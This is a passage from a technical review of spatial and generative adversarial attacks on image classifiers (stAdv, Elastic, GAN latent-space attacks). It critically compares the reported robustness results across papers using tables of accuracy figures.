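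### Adversarially trained networks

The paper's most influential claim is that stAdv succeeds against defences that stop pixel attacks. Xiao and colleagues tested it against adversarial training with examples from the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), adversarial training with PGD examples, and ensemble adversarial training, which adds examples computed on other networks. The table gives the range of attack success rates across these three defences.

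| Network | FGSM | C&W | stAdv |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, model A | 1.6–4.4% | 3.0–4.6% | 32.6–48.4% |
| MNIST, model B | 2.7–9.0% | 3.0–4.5% | 46.1–50.2% |
| MNIST, model C | 1.5–3.2% | 0.9–1.0% | 28.1–30.4% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-32 | 10.0–22.8% | 10.3–21.4% | 36.9–49.2% |
| CIFAR-10, wide ResNet-34 | 4.7–14.9% | 7.6–13.9% | 29.6–31.7% |

FGSM and C&W had to stay within an l_infinity budget of 0.3 on MNIST and 8 levels on CIFAR-10, the same budgets used to train the defences, while stAdv had no pixel budget. The table therefore supports the claim that these defences don't protect against warped images, but not that stAdv is the better search method.

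It is also unclear whether Xiao and colleagues computed the attacks on the defended networks or on the undefended versions. They write that they generated the examples "in the white-box setting" and then tested the defences against them, which fits either reading. They also describe the examples as "generated against" the ordinary networks, which suggests that the figures measure transfer, usually a much weaker test than a direct attack on the defended networks.

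Results from Mądry and colleagues suggest the same thing. Their PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network misclassified 14.4% of images when FGSM computed its perturbations on an undefended copy, and 43.9% when it computed them on the network itself. The corresponding figure in the stAdv paper, for a network built from the same laboratory's code, is 14.9%. This isn't conclusive, because a direct attack aimed at particular target classes would also score below 43.9%. The MNIST figures don't help, because FGSM has little success against PGD-trained MNIST networks whether it uses a copy or the network itself.

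One illustration in the paper shows a transfer test on a single photograph of a cinema. Xiao and colleagues computed three attacks on an ordinary Inception-v3, each aiming for the label "missile", and then ran the resulting images through an adversarially trained Inception-v3. The second model classified the FGSM and C&W images correctly but still labelled the stAdv image "missile".

Later researchers ran flow attacks directly on defended CIFAR-10 networks. Zhang and Wang limited each flow vector to 0.3 pixels. *Functional Adversarial Attacks* (Laidlaw and Feizi, 2019) and *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2020) also report flow attacks. All of the defended networks were adversarially trained within an l_infinity budget of 8/255. The table shows accuracy, so lower figures mean a stronger attack.

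| Source | Ordinary network, flow attack | Defended network, no attack | Defended network, pixel attack | Defended network, flow attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Wang | 0.1% | 85.7% | 44.9% | 45.6% |
| Laidlaw and Feizi | 0.9% | 84.8% | 30.6% | 16.0% |
| Laidlaw and colleagues | 0.0% | 86.8% | 49.0% | 4.8% |

The networks and attack settings differ too much to rank the rows, but all three defended networks did better against flow attacks than the ordinary ones, so training against pixel attacks gives some protection. The flow attack and the pixel attack were about equally damaging in the study with the 0.3-pixel limit, while the flow attack did far more damage in the other two. If the original table does report transfer, it understates how vulnerable defended networks are to a direct attack.

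Training on warped images helps very little against pixel attacks. A network that Laidlaw and colleagues trained on stAdv examples kept 53.9% accuracy against stAdv and 0.1% against l_infinity attacks. The result was less extreme under Zhang and Wang's tight limit, where a flow-trained network kept 70.8% against flows and 18.7% against PGD. They concluded that the two kinds of attack partly overlap. Attackers can also combine the two, and when Laidlaw and Feizi optimised a warp and a pixel change together, their pixel-trained network's accuracy fell to 2.7%, from 30.6% under the pixel attack alone.

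Sun, Li and Lin (2021), in *Pareto Adversarial Robustness*, reach a more optimistic conclusion. They trained networks with increasing numbers of PGD steps on three datasets and found that accuracy under flow attacks rose steadily with pixel robustness. But their flow attack was very mild. On CIFAR-10 it took at most 15 steps of 0.001, so no component of a vector could move more than 0.015 from its starting value, a twentieth of the nominal limit of 0.3. The correlation may hold only for tiny displacements.

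### Blurring the image

Xiao and colleagues also tested a simple defence that replaces each pixel with the average of the 3 by 3 block around it before classification. For stAdv images, this restored accuracy to 59–80% on the MNIST networks and to 45% and 50% on the two CIFAR-10 networks. They compare these figures with about 70% for FGSM images and about 80% for C&W images, and conclude that stAdv images are harder to repair. This comparison is loose because the C&W figure comes from Carlini and Wagner's earlier paper, and accuracy on the third MNIST network was restored just as well for stAdv images.

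Xiao et al. then built the averaging step into the network as an extra layer and ran stAdv on the combination, again with a success rate of nearly 100%. Averaging is differentiable, so the optimiser can find a deformation that still fools the network after averaging. The first test therefore measured how well a fixed set of images withstands an unexpected blur, and images that lie just across the decision boundary are easy to push back. The paper doesn't describe an equivalent adaptive test for the adversarially trained networks.

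### The human study

To check whether people notice the warping, Xiao and colleagues made 600 adversarial images from ImageNet-style photographs and recruited 93 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each trial showed an original and its stAdv version side by side for two seconds, and the worker then had unlimited time to choose the more realistic one. Each worker could do at most 50 trials, and each pair received about five judgements.

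Workers favoured the stAdv image in 47.01% of the 2,740 judgements, with a stated margin of 1.96 percentage points. The expected figure for indistinguishable images is 50%. If the judgements were independent, the gap is about three standard errors, so the workers could probably tell the images apart slightly better than chance. They would produce the same result by spotting the altered image in about 6% of trials and guessing in the rest. This supports the paper's phrase "almost indistinguishable", at least for a two-second look.

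The workers in Xiao et al.'s study saw only stAdv images and originals, not FGSM or C&W images. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) nevertheless reports that the study showed humans perceive stAdv images as closer to the originals than FGSM and C&W images. Xiao et al. compare stAdv with pixel attacks only through example pictures.

Laidlaw and colleagues later ran a stricter test, in which people saw an original and an attacked photograph one after the other, for one second each, and judged whether the two were the same. With three increasingly loose limits on stAdv, people answered "different" for 8%, 17% and 37% of pairs, compared with 4.1% of identical pairs. Whether people notice the warping thus depends heavily on how much of it the attacker may use, which the original objective does not specify.

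Neither study asked people to name the object, so neither tested whether the altered images kept their class. A convincing photograph of a different animal could score 50% in the realism test. This hardly matters for photographs with tiny displacements, since warping a bike by a fraction of a pixel doesn't turn it into something else. It matters more for MNIST, where the displacements were probably much larger. Xiao and colleagues say that their altered digits clearly keep their class, but their only evidence is the pictures.

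### Bending or scrambling

Sun and colleagues examined stAdv's output on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Caltech-256, a collection of photographs in 256 categories. Whatever the value of τ, the attack tended to permute pixels locally within certain regions and did not deform the object's shape. In high-resolution photographs, the effect looked mostly like a local blur. These results differ from the usual description of stAdv as smoothly bending the image.

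Their two reasons are that rearranging a few pixels where colours change sharply is enough to fool the network, and that nothing in the objective describes a change of shape the way the formula for a rotation does.

A small calculation shows how the flow penalty allows this. Two adjacent pixels with values 0.2 and 0.8 swap values if their flow vectors are +1 and −1 and everything around them stays still. If each pixel has four neighbours, the differences between neighbouring vectors add up to 16, since the formula counts every pair twice. With τ = 0.05, the swap has a penalty of 0.8. Vectors of +0.5 and −0.5 blur the pixels instead, giving both the value 0.5, for a penalty of 0.4. Moving a block of 10 by 10 pixels by one pixel, as a real change of shape might require, has a penalty of 4.0 because of the differences along the block's border. With the same total penalty, the attack could make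 five separate swaps at the places where the network is most sensitive.

Sun and colleagues show the effect in pictures but don't measure it. The flow sizes that Xiao and colleagues report allow a rough check, because the ratio between two of their figures doesn't depend on the missing unit. Again assuming four neighbours, the vectors of adjacent pixels typically differ by about 8% of the typical vector length on MNIST, 40% on CIFAR-10 and 67% on the photographs. If all the vectors were random and independent, the difference would be about 141%. The flow fields are therefore mostly smooth on digits and quite rough on photographs. This agrees with the later finding for photographs but less well for MNIST, where much of the movement may come from large, nearly uniform displacements that the penalty barely affects.

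So "elastic" describes the digits better than the photographs. People may miss the changes in a photograph because they are tiny and local, rather than because the image has been deformed in a natural-looking way.

### Contemporaries and descendants

Two other spatial attacks appeared at about the same time. ADef builds its flow field through repeated small deformations and has no total-variation term in a joint objective. Engstrom and colleagues used rotations and shifts, which can't scramble neighbouring pixels but can move an object much further than stAdv normally does. Sun and colleagues combined the two approaches by adding a flow field to a six-parameter transformation that covers rotation, shifting, scaling and shearing.

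Most later work keeps the warping formula of stAdv and changes what the flow field applies to:

- *Generalizing Universal Adversarial Attacks Beyond Additive Perturbations* (2020) looks for a single flow field that fools a network on many different images, with the same kind of smoothness penalty.
- *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples by Spatial Chroma-Shift* (2021) uses a flow field to shift an image's colour information.
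- *SSTA* (2023) confines the flow to a mask around the most salient region and replaces L-BFGS with AdamW, a standard optimiser for training neural networks.

*ARMOR* (2026) still uses the original objective in one of several attacks on classifiers that label images as real or fake. The system can blend the attacks, and it keeps the result that scores best on the classifier's confidence and on structural similarity to the original image.

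Other recent methods replace the vector at every pixel with a small number of control points. *SRAW-Attack* (2026) warps radar images with thin-plate splines, which interpolate smoothly between the control points. The attacker has far fewer numbers to optimise, and neighbouring pixels can't easily move in unrelated directions. Smoothness is then built into the decoder instead of depending on the weight of a penalty.

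*AutoFFS* (2026) applies the same idea to planning facial feminisation surgery. It deforms a three-dimensional scan until a group of classifiers assigns it to the target class. The control points start with no displacement, and two penalties discourage rapid spatial changes. The method also feeds the classifiers mirrored copies of the scan to encourage symmetrical results. This is technically a targeted attack, but its purpose is the opposite of stAdv's, because a surgical plan is useful only if it changes the class that people perceive as well as the one the classifiers assign.

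## The Elastic attack: a bounded version for large images

Elastic is an adaptation of stAdv that puts a hard limit on displacement and smooths the flow field directly instead of penalising roughness. Kang and colleagues developed it to study how well classifiers withstand "unforeseen" attacks, meaning attacks not used in their training. The study, *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, has appeared in several versions. Daniel Kang is the first author of the early versions, which began in 2019, and Maximilian Kaufmann is the first author of the final one, from 2023, so other papers cite the attack under either name. Kang and colleagues announced the work on OpenAI's website in August 2019 and recommended Elastic as one of four attacks for testing defences. The final version contains nineteen attacks outside the l_p balls, and Elastic is the only one that Kaufmann and colleagues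 don't count as new.

The Elastic attack is easy to confuse by name with EAD ("elastic-net attacks to deep neural networks"), which a different group published in 2018. EAD changes pixel values instead of bending the image. It is named after the elastic net, a statistical penalty that combines the l_1 norm (the sum of the absolute changes) with the squared l_2 norm. Kang and colleagues cite it separately, as an l_1 attack.

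### Smoothing a raw field

The attacker chooses a raw field W, which has two numbers per pixel, each between −ε and ε. A Gaussian kernel, a bell-shaped set of weights, replaces each entry with a weighted average of the entries around it. This gives the flow field V, which warps the image by the same bilinear formula as in stAdv. For a 224 by 224 image, the kernel covers 25 by 25 pixels, and its standard deviation σ, which sets the width of the bell, is about 3 pixels.

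Elastic is still an attack in a designed latent space. The latent variables are the entries of W, and the decoder smooths them and then warps the image. Each step of PGD works as follows:

1. Smooth the horizontal and vertical parts of W to get V.
2. Warp the original image with V and compute the model's loss on the result.
3. Use the chain rule to carry the gradient back through the warp and the smoothing to W.
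4. Take a step on W and cut any entry that has left the range from −ε to ε back to the nearest end.

Because the kernel is symmetric, the third step also smooths the gradient. In stAdv, a flow vector in a flat patch of sky gets no gradient from the model's loss, but in Elastic the raw entry at the same place gets one if an edge is within the kernel's reach of 12 pixels, because that entry helps move the edge.

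| | stAdv | Elastic (early version) |
|---|---|---|
| Variables | The flow field itself | A raw field, smoothed to give the flow field |
| Smoothness | Total-variation penalty with weight τ | Gaussian kernel |
| Limit on displacement | None | ε pixels in each direction |
| Optimiser | L-BFGS with a line search | PGD |
| Search ends | When deforming less would lose the target class | After a fixed number of steps |
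| Perturbation set | None fixed in advance | Fixed by the image, ε and the kernel |

The fixed set removes the problem that Zhang and Wang raised about stAdv, because the allowed warped images are now the same for every network. PGD can still miss the most damaging image in that set, so the accuracy it measures may be higher than the worst-case accuracy.

### What the smoothing guarantees

The bounds below follow from the construction if the kernel's weights sum to 1 and we treat the pixel grid as continuous. Kang and colleagues don't derive them.

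The simplest bound is on displacement. A weighted average of numbers between −ε and ε also lies between −ε and ε, so no component of V exceeds ε in magnitude. If both components reach that limit, the vector has its maximum length of √2ε, or about 1.41ε.

The kernel also limits how quickly the displacement can change from one pixel to the next. The steepest change occurs when every raw entry to the left of some line is −ε and every entry to the right is +ε. Smoothing turns this jump into an S-shaped curve, whose steepest slope is

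2ε / (σ√(2π)) ≈ 0.27ε per pixel, for σ = 3.

With ε = 2, for example, the displacement rises from −1.37 three pixels left of the line to +1.37 three pixels right of it, with a slope of 0.53 on the line. Neighbouring pixels there take their values from points 1.53 pixels apart in the original, so the picture shrinks locally by about a third. If the signs are reversed, the points are 0.47 pixels apart and the picture stretches locally to about twice its width.

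If the slope went below −1, the warp would fold: the reading points would run backwards, and part of the picture would appear again as a mirror image. When only one component changes along a row, folding requires ε to exceed about 3.8. The worst case is a diagonal line across which both components change at once, because their effects combine to give a rate of √2 · 0.27ε, or about 0.38ε. If ε is below about 2.6, that rate stays below 1 and the warp cannot fold.

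The early version tests Elastic on large images with limits of 0.25, 0.5, 2, 4, 8 and 16 pixels. Only the three smallest limits rule out folding. At the 16-pixel limit, a pixel can take its value from a point 16 pixels (7% of the image's width) away in each direction.

Smoothing also prevents the local scrambling that Sun and colleagues observed in stAdv. Swapping two neighbouring pixels requires their flow vectors to differ by 2. Elastic can't produce such a difference unless ε is at least 7.5, and even then the surrounding pixels would have to move as well. The attacker therefore has to move whole patches of the picture. Setting a single raw entry to ε moves its pixel by only 0.018ε, while setting a 12 by 12 block of entries to ε moves the pixel at its centre by 0.91ε.

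The smoothing considerably reduces the attacker's freedom. A kernel with σ = 3 reduces random variation as much as averaging 113 independent entries, so the 100,352 numbers in W behave very roughly like 900 independent ones. Kaufmann and colleagues say they added the smoothing to make the attack suitable for high-resolution images. They may have done so because stAdv produces rough flow fields on photographs.

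None of these bounds guarantees that the label survives, since even a smooth warp without folds can close the gap in a handwritten 5.

The numbers apply only to the early version. In the final version, Kaufmann and colleagues instead limit the l_2 norm of the field to 0.1, 0.25 or 0.5 for low, medium and high distortion. The unit is probably not pixels, because random fields, without optimisation, lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy from 75.2% to 62.8%. Shifts of a quarter of a pixel, which the smoothing would reduce further, could hardly have that effect. The threshold of 2.6 therefore does not show whether the warps behind the 2023 results fold.

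### Training against Elastic

For the early version, Kang and colleagues trained 48 networks on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, using ResNet-50, a widely used design with 50 layers. They trained each network against one of eight attacks. For each training attack, they picked a wrong class at random as the target and a random size between zero and the limit. Varying the size improved accuracy against small distortions.

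Adversarial training used 10 attack steps per image for the other attacks but 30 for Elastic, because Elastic was harder to optimise. Each attack step needs its own pass through the network, and the training update needs one more, so training against Elastic takes nearly three times as long.

Part of the difficulty may come from the bilinear formula, whose gradient reflects the image only as far as the next pixel. The step size was ε divided by the square root of the number of steps. With a limit ε of 8 pixels, each of ten steps would move a raw entry by 2.5 pixels, well beyond the gradient's reliable range. Using thirty steps reduces each move to 1.5 pixels.

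Kang and colleagues used 200 steps for testing. Repeating the tests with 50 steps changed the results only slightly, so a longer run of the same search would probably find little more, though a different search method might.

Training against Elastic works well for attacks of moderate size. An ordinary network was 86.7% accurate on unaltered images. The best Elastic-trained networks were 78.1% accurate under attacks of up to 2 pixels, 75.6% at 4 pixels and 57.0% at 8 pixels, but only 22.5% at 16 pixels.

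Training against Elastic and pixel changes together was much less successful. At each training step, Kang and colleagues computed both attacks and updated the network on whichever image had the higher loss. The table shows the networks' scores for Unforeseen Attack Robustness (UAR), where 100 means a network does about as well as the best networks trained against the attack being tested.

| Limits in training | l_infinity score, trained on l_infinity only | l_infinity score, trained on both | Elastic score, trained on Elastic only | Elastic score, trained on both |
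|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 levels, 2 pixels | 72 | 68 | 68 | 63 |
| 8 levels, 4 pixels | 83 | 35 | 81 | 65 |
| 16 levels, 8 pixels | 89 | 69 | 91 | 43 |

In every row, the network trained on both attacks does worse against each of them than the network trained on that attack alone. The gap is small at the lowest limits and large at the others. Joint training doesn't always produce a large gap. A network trained on both l_infinity and l_2 changes scored 80 and 87, close to the 83 and 89 of networks trained on only one of them.

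The rule for choosing the image may be part of the problem. If one attack nearly always produces the higher loss, the network hardly ever trains on the other. The middle row fits this explanation, since the jointly trained network's l_infinity score of 35 is close to the 36 from Elastic training alone. But the scores vary so much between rows that unstable training could also be the cause, and these are only three networks.

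Data augmentation, which trains a network on randomly altered images without any attack, also helped somewhat. AugMix, which blends several simple random alterations of each image, raised a ResNet-50's Elastic score from 25 to 39.

### Accuracy on ImageNet

In the final version, Kaufmann and colleagues tested much newer models on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. The Elastic figures below are for medium distortion, with 100 steps. The pixel attack is PGD with an l_infinity budget of 4/255.

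| Model | No attack | Pixel PGD | Elastic |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| ResNet-50, trained on l_infinity attacks (8/255) | 54.5% | 38.9% | 11.8% |
| ResNet-50, trained on l_2 attacks | 56.1% | 34.1% | 11.9% |
| ResNet-50 with CutMix | 78.6% | 0.5% | 17.9% |
| ConvNeXt-base, trained on l_infinity attacks (4/255) | 76.1% | 58.0% | 23.8% |
| ViT-base, trained on l_infinity attacks (4/255) | 76.8% | 57.1% | 26.3% |
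| Swin-base | 85.3% | 0.0% | 31.4% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large | 87.3% | 0.0% | 39.1% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-huge | 86.3% | 0.0% | 42.5% |
| DINOv2 (large) | 86.1% | 15.3% | 42.6% |

The four ResNet-50 rows are the fairest comparison because they share an architecture. Training on pixel attacks raised accuracy under Elastic from 4.4% to about 12%, but lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 20 percentage points or more. CutMix, which pastes a patch of one training image into another, raised accuracy under Elastic further and also improved accuracy on unaltered images, but gave almost no protection against pixel attacks.

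Two models can rank in opposite orders under pixel attacks and under Elastic. ConvNeXt-V2-large, a modern convolutional network without adversarial training, falls to 0.0% accuracy under pixel PGD but keeps 39.1% under Elastic. The older ConvNeXt-base, with adversarial training, keeps 58.0% under pixel PGD but only 23.8% under Elastic.

The two ConvNeXts also differ in size, design and training data, so their results don't show that adversarial training makes a network more vulnerable to warps. Kaufmann and colleagues found that accuracy under Elastic rose with model size within the ConvNeXt-V2 family. They also attribute much of the improvement in average accuracy across their eight main attacks to self-supervised pretraining, in which a model first learns from images without labels. The newest models in the table all combine several such advantages, so the table can't show how much each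 one contributes to the Elastic result.

The ranking may also depend on the size of the distortion. In the early version, a network trained on l_2 attacks seemed to withstand Elastic well at small sizes but failed at large ones.

DINOv2's 42.6% may be too high, because PGD overestimated the same model's accuracy in the pixel tests. Accuracy under pixel PGD fell only from 16.7% to 14.4% as the budget grew from 2/255 to 8/255. An attack with four times the budget should do much more damage, so the search was probably failing. Stronger attacks from AutoAttack reduced the accuracy to 0.0% at all three budgets. For the l_infinity-trained ResNet-50 at 4/255, they reduced it only from 38.9% to 33.8%.

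AutoAttack searches pixel balls, and Kaufmann and colleagues report no equivalent check for Elastic. ConvNeXt-V2's result is a little more trustworthy, because PGD easily found pixel attacks on it. But a search that works on pixels can get stuck in a space of flow fields, so 39.1% is also only an upper estimate.

Unrecognisable images can't explain most of the models' errors. In a multiple-choice test on a subset of ImageNet classes, a majority vote of four people gave the correct label for 92.0% of Elastic images and 95.4% of unaltered ones. People judged 2.0% of the Elastic images and 4.2% of the unaltered ones too corrupted or ambiguous to label. That leaves wrong labels for about 6% of the Elastic images but only 0.4% of the originals, so the warps cause some human errors, though far fewer than the models make. The comparison somewhat favours the people, who chose from a short list while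 the models chose from 1,000 classes.

### Random warps and transfer

Random warps lower accuracy even when they are not optimised. In a separate experiment on 1,000 images, unoptimised Elastic fields reduced a ResNet-50's accuracy from 75.2% to 62.8%, and optimised ones reduced it to 22.2%. The corresponding figure in the main results is 4.4%, which suggests that the attack was weaker in this experiment. Random changes within the pixel ball lowered the same network's accuracy by only about one percentage point.

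This matters for transfer attacks. Kaufmann and colleagues computed Elastic images on the ResNet-50 and tested them on three other models:

| Target model | No attack | Random warp | Warp computed on ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-small | 78.5% | 70.2% | 62.7% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-tiny | 82.1% | 75.2% | 69.0% |
| Swin-small, trained on l_infinity attacks | 71.1% | 62.0% | 56.7% |

A random warp would have caused more than half of each drop. Pixel PGD looks weaker on the same targets, leaving them at 73.1%, 74.8% and 70.6%, but almost all of its effect comes from optimisation. If we count only what optimisation adds, Elastic transfers better to the ViT and the Swin, and pixel PGD transfers slightly better to the ConvNeXt. A transfer test of any warping attack therefore needs to compare it with a random warp of the same size.

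### Later results on CIFAR-10

Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) report more recent figures in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, a paper on how to update a robust model when new attacks appear. They trained WideResNet-28-10 networks, each against a single attack, and tested every network on twelve attacks. The results below are for CIFAR-10, with Elastic at the medium strength from the 2023 benchmark.

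| Trained against | No attack | Elastic | stAdv | l_infinity (8/255) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l_2 (0.5) | 91.1% | 45.1% | 0.8% | 29.4% |
| l_infinity (8/255) | 85.5% | 51.0% | 6.3% | 51.0% |
| stAdv | 87.1% | 76.0% | 56.2% | 0.1% |
| Elastic | 94.1% | 79.5% | 7.5% | 0.0% |

On CIFAR-10, the pixel-trained networks are 45.1% and 51.0% accurate under Elastic, compared with about 12% for the pixel-trained ResNet-50s on ImageNet. The higher accuracy isn't evidence of progress, because CIFAR-10 has ten classes instead of 1,000, and the images and networks also differ.

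In the last two rows, a network trained on stAdv does almost as well against Elastic as one trained on Elastic itself, but the network trained on Elastic has little resistance to stAdv. This may be because Elastic's smoothing leaves no rough flow fields to train on, whereas stAdv can produce both rough and smooth ones.

Differences in strength could also produce this pattern. At these settings, stAdv is the stronger attack, since the network trained on it keeps only 56.2% under it, while the Elastic-trained network keeps 79.5% under Elastic. Training on a stronger warp may prepare a network for a weaker one. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to match the attacks in strength.

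Elastic training gave no useful protection against pixel attacks at 8/255, where accuracy was 0.02%. The early ImageNet study had found more protection, with l_infinity scores of 31 to 37 for Elastic-trained networks and 7 for an ordinary one. However, that study averaged over budgets as small as 1/255 and aimed its attacks at a random class, and both choices make attacks easier to withstand. Elastic training did help against some other changes. The network kept 53.7% accuracy under Snow, an attack that overlays snowflakes, compared with 24.6% and 36.8% for the two pixel-trained networks.

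Dai and colleagues also tested extra penalties that discourage a network's outputs or internal features from changing when an attack alters the input. One of them, variation regularization, comes from *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2022). It penalises the largest distance between the features of any two altered versions of an image. In the 2025 tests, applying it to the network's output scores raised the l_2-trained network's accuracy from 45.1% to 48.4% under Elastic and from 0.8% to 13.4% under stAdv.

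A related penalty, on the distance between the outputs for the original and the attacked image, had an erratic effect on the Elastic-trained network's accuracy under stAdv. This accuracy was 7.5% without the penalty, 51.4% with a weight of 0.1, 17.6% with 0.2 and 40.1% with 0.5, while accuracy under Elastic stayed at about 80%. A real improvement would probably not rise and fall like this as the weight increases. Either robustness to stAdv varies greatly between training runs, or the 20-step stAdv search fails on some of these networks. Either way, the 51.4% is weak evidence that Elastic training can be made to protect against rougher warps.

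## Attacks that search the latent space of a generative adversarial network

stAdv and Elastic can only move around what a photograph already contains. The generator of a GAN can draw something new, such as a digit in different handwriting or a pair of glasses. An attacker who searches this learned latent space can make much larger changes, but can no longer argue that the label survives because the picture has barely moved.

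In *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018) describe an attack that does not start from an original image. They compare it to making a fake stop sign instead of putting stickers on an existing one. The fake sign could have a different font or size, so that every driver recognises it but the classifier misclassifies it.

### Unrestricted adversarial examples

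Song and colleagues start from the broad definition of an adversarial example as an image x for which o(x) ≠ f(x), where o(x) is the label a person gives the image and f(x) is the label the classifier gives it. They add only that x must look realistic to people, and call any such image an unrestricted adversarial example.

A norm-bounded adversarial example x must meet these two conditions and also lie within distance ε of a test image x' that has the same true label and that the classifier labels correctly. Every norm-bounded adversarial example is therefore also an unrestricted one.

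The unrestricted set also includes ordinary mistakes, such as a test photograph that the classifier gets wrong without any attack. Such images are therefore expected for any imperfect classifier, and the harder question is whether an attacker can produce them on demand.

To do so, the attacker needs to know o(x) for an unlabelled image. A norm-bounded attack uses the label of the nearby test image. Song and colleagues instead take the label from a class-conditional GAN, whose generator g(z, y) receives a random code z and a label y and is meant to produce an image of class y. The version they use, AC-GAN, trains an auxiliary classifier c alongside the generator and rewards the generator when c recovers the intended label.

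### The search

The attack fixes an intended class y and then works as follows:

1. Draw a random starting code z⁰ from a normal distribution and set z = z⁰.
2. Generate g(z, y) and compute the loss L₀ + λ₁L₁ + λ₂L₂.
3. Change z by gradient descent, and repeat for 100 to 500 steps.
4. Keep the image if the target classifier gives the desired wrong label. Otherwise, go back to step 1 with a new starting code.

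The three terms of the loss are

- L₀ = −log f(t | g(z, y)), where f(t | x) is the probability that the target classifier gives to the wrong label t
- L₁ = (1/m) Σ max(|zᵢ − zᵢ⁰| − ε, 0), where m is the length of the code
- L₂ = −log c(y | g(z, y)), where c(y | x) is the auxiliary classifier's probability for the intended label

L₀ rewards images that fool the target classifier. In an untargeted attack, it uses the wrong label that is currently most probable. L₁ keeps the code near its starting point by penalizing each entry that moves more than ε from its starting value, and the penalty grows steadily with the distance beyond ε. L₂ rewards images that a second classifier, c, still assigns to the intended class. Song and colleagues hope that the two classifiers make largely unrelated mistakes, so that an image that fools the target will still get the right label from c.

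The limit is soft, unlike Elastic's hard limit on displacement. For example, suppose the code has 128 entries, ε is 0.1 and λ₁ is 100. Moving one entry by 0.4 exceeds the allowance by 0.3 and adds 100 · 0.3/128, or about 0.23, to the loss. If that move raises the wrong label's probability from 1% to 50%, L₀ falls from 4.6 to 0.7, so the total loss falls. Moving all 128 entries by 0.15 adds 5, which is more than the same 3.9 drop in L₀ would offset.

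Song and colleagues include L₁, which limits the distance from the starting code, to make the results varied. Without it, the search might end at the same image of each class every time. There is no original image to stay close to, because the starting code decodes to a random generated digit or face. The label is correct only if the generator produces an image of the requested class.

On MNIST, the attack depends even more on the generator because Song and colleagues set λ₂ to 0 in every run, including those against certified defences. The auxiliary classifier therefore helped to train the generator but took no part in the search.

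They also tried adding a small, trainable pixel change to the generated image. Ordinary pixel attacks are a special case of this version, in which the "generator" looks up test image number z, z is fixed, and only the pixel change is optimised.

### Certified digit classifiers

Song and colleagues attacked two MNIST classifiers that had certified defences, one by Raghunathan and colleagues and one by Kolter and Wong. A certificate proves that no change within a given pixel ball can alter the classifier's answer for a particular image. The certificates guaranteed that any attack within an l_infinity radius of 0.1 would succeed on at most 35.0% of images for the first classifier and 5.8% for the second.

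For each digit, the attack produced 1,000 images that the target misclassified. Five workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk then labelled each image as a digit or "not a digit", and an image counted as a success only if a majority chose the intended digit. The same procedure labelled 99.6% of real MNIST images correctly.

| Defence | Cap on norm-bounded attacks | GAN attack, all digits | GAN attack, digit 1 |
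|---|---|---|---|
| Raghunathan and colleagues | 35.0% | 86.6% | 48.3% |
| Kolter and Wong | 5.8% | 88.8% | 57.3% |

The attack succeeded far less often on the digit 1 than on any other. The next lowest success rate was for 7, at about 81% against both defences. Without the 1s, the overall rates would be about 91% and 92%. A 1 is a single stroke, so the search may have few ways to change it that fool the classifier and still leave a clear 1.

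The first two columns of figures have different denominators. The cap is a share of dataset images, while the GAN attack's rate is a share of images that had already fooled the classifier. A failed search doesn't lower the rate, because the attack starts again with a new code. The 88.8% therefore measures how often the label still fit the image, not how hard the errors were to find.

Song and colleagues say that they did not break the defences, since the certificate covers only a small ball around each dataset image and the generated digits lie outside those balls. In *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs*, Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2019) checked ten digits from a related GAN attack that were chosen because they looked similar to the training data. The smallest l_infinity distance to any training image was 0.838, more than eight times the certified radius.

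A pixel attack can also get past the certificates if its budget is large enough. Song and colleagues raised the PGD budget to 0.31 for one defence and 0.2 for the other, which gave success rates of 86.0% and 83.5%. They then showed people an attacked digit beside a real one and asked which was synthetic. People picked out the PGD images 92.9% and 87.6% of the time, and the GAN images 76.8% and 78.2% of the time. The GAN images were harder to spot, but people still identified them far more often than the 50% expected if they were indistinguishable from real ones.

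### House numbers, faces and transfer

Song and colleagues next tested targeted attacks on adversarially trained networks, using SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers, and CelebA, which contains about 200,000 photographs of celebrities. The CelebA classifier had to label each celebrity as male or female. They again counted an image only if a majority of workers confirmed its intended label.

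| Data | Accuracy, no attack | PGD success | GAN attack | GAN attack with pixel change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.4% | 10.4% | 85.2% | 85.0% |
| SVHN | 96.3% | 59.9% | 84.2% | 91.6% |
| CelebA | 97.3% | 20.5% | 91.1% | 86.7% |

The PGD figures come from untargeted attacks within a pixel budget and show only that training had made the networks somewhat resistant. Adding a pixel change strengthened the attack on SVHN but weakened it on CelebA, so the attack's success doesn't depend on that change.

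All five workers agreed on a label for only about half of the images, so many successes probably rested on majorities of four to one or three to two. This suggests that the search often ends at ambiguous digits and faces, where a classifier's error is more understandable.

The latent search also found errors that were mostly specific to the network under attack. Song and colleagues took the confirmed MNIST images that fooled the adversarially trained network and tested them on five other classifiers. A network with the same architecture but ordinary training classified 95.1% of them correctly, two other uncertified networks classified 92.7% and 93.7% correctly, and two certified classifiers 77.1% and 84.3%. With the added pixel change of up to 0.3, accuracy across the five fell to between 63.0% and 84.9%.

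Song and colleagues explain the attack by applying the linear argument of Goodfellow and colleagues to the entries of the code instead of the pixels. They also argue that when the classifier and the generator disagree about a label, the classifier is more likely to be wrong. Their proof for random linear functions implies that a function that turns a short code into many pixel values, as a generator does, is less sensitive to small input changes than one that turns many pixel values into a few scores, as a classifier does. But the proof assumes independent weights, which doesn't fit well with the extremely uneven stretching that Wang and Ponce measured in real GANs, so the human labels are better evidence that the classifier is wrong.

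### Starting from a real image

An attacker who wants to alter a particular photograph must first find its latent code, and a GAN has no encoder to supply one. *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples* (Zhao, Dua and Singh, 2017) trains a second network, the inverter I, to map an image to a code from which the generator G can reconstruct it. The training loss compares a real image x with its reconstruction G(I(x)), and a random code z with the code I(G(z)) that the inverter recovers from the generated image.

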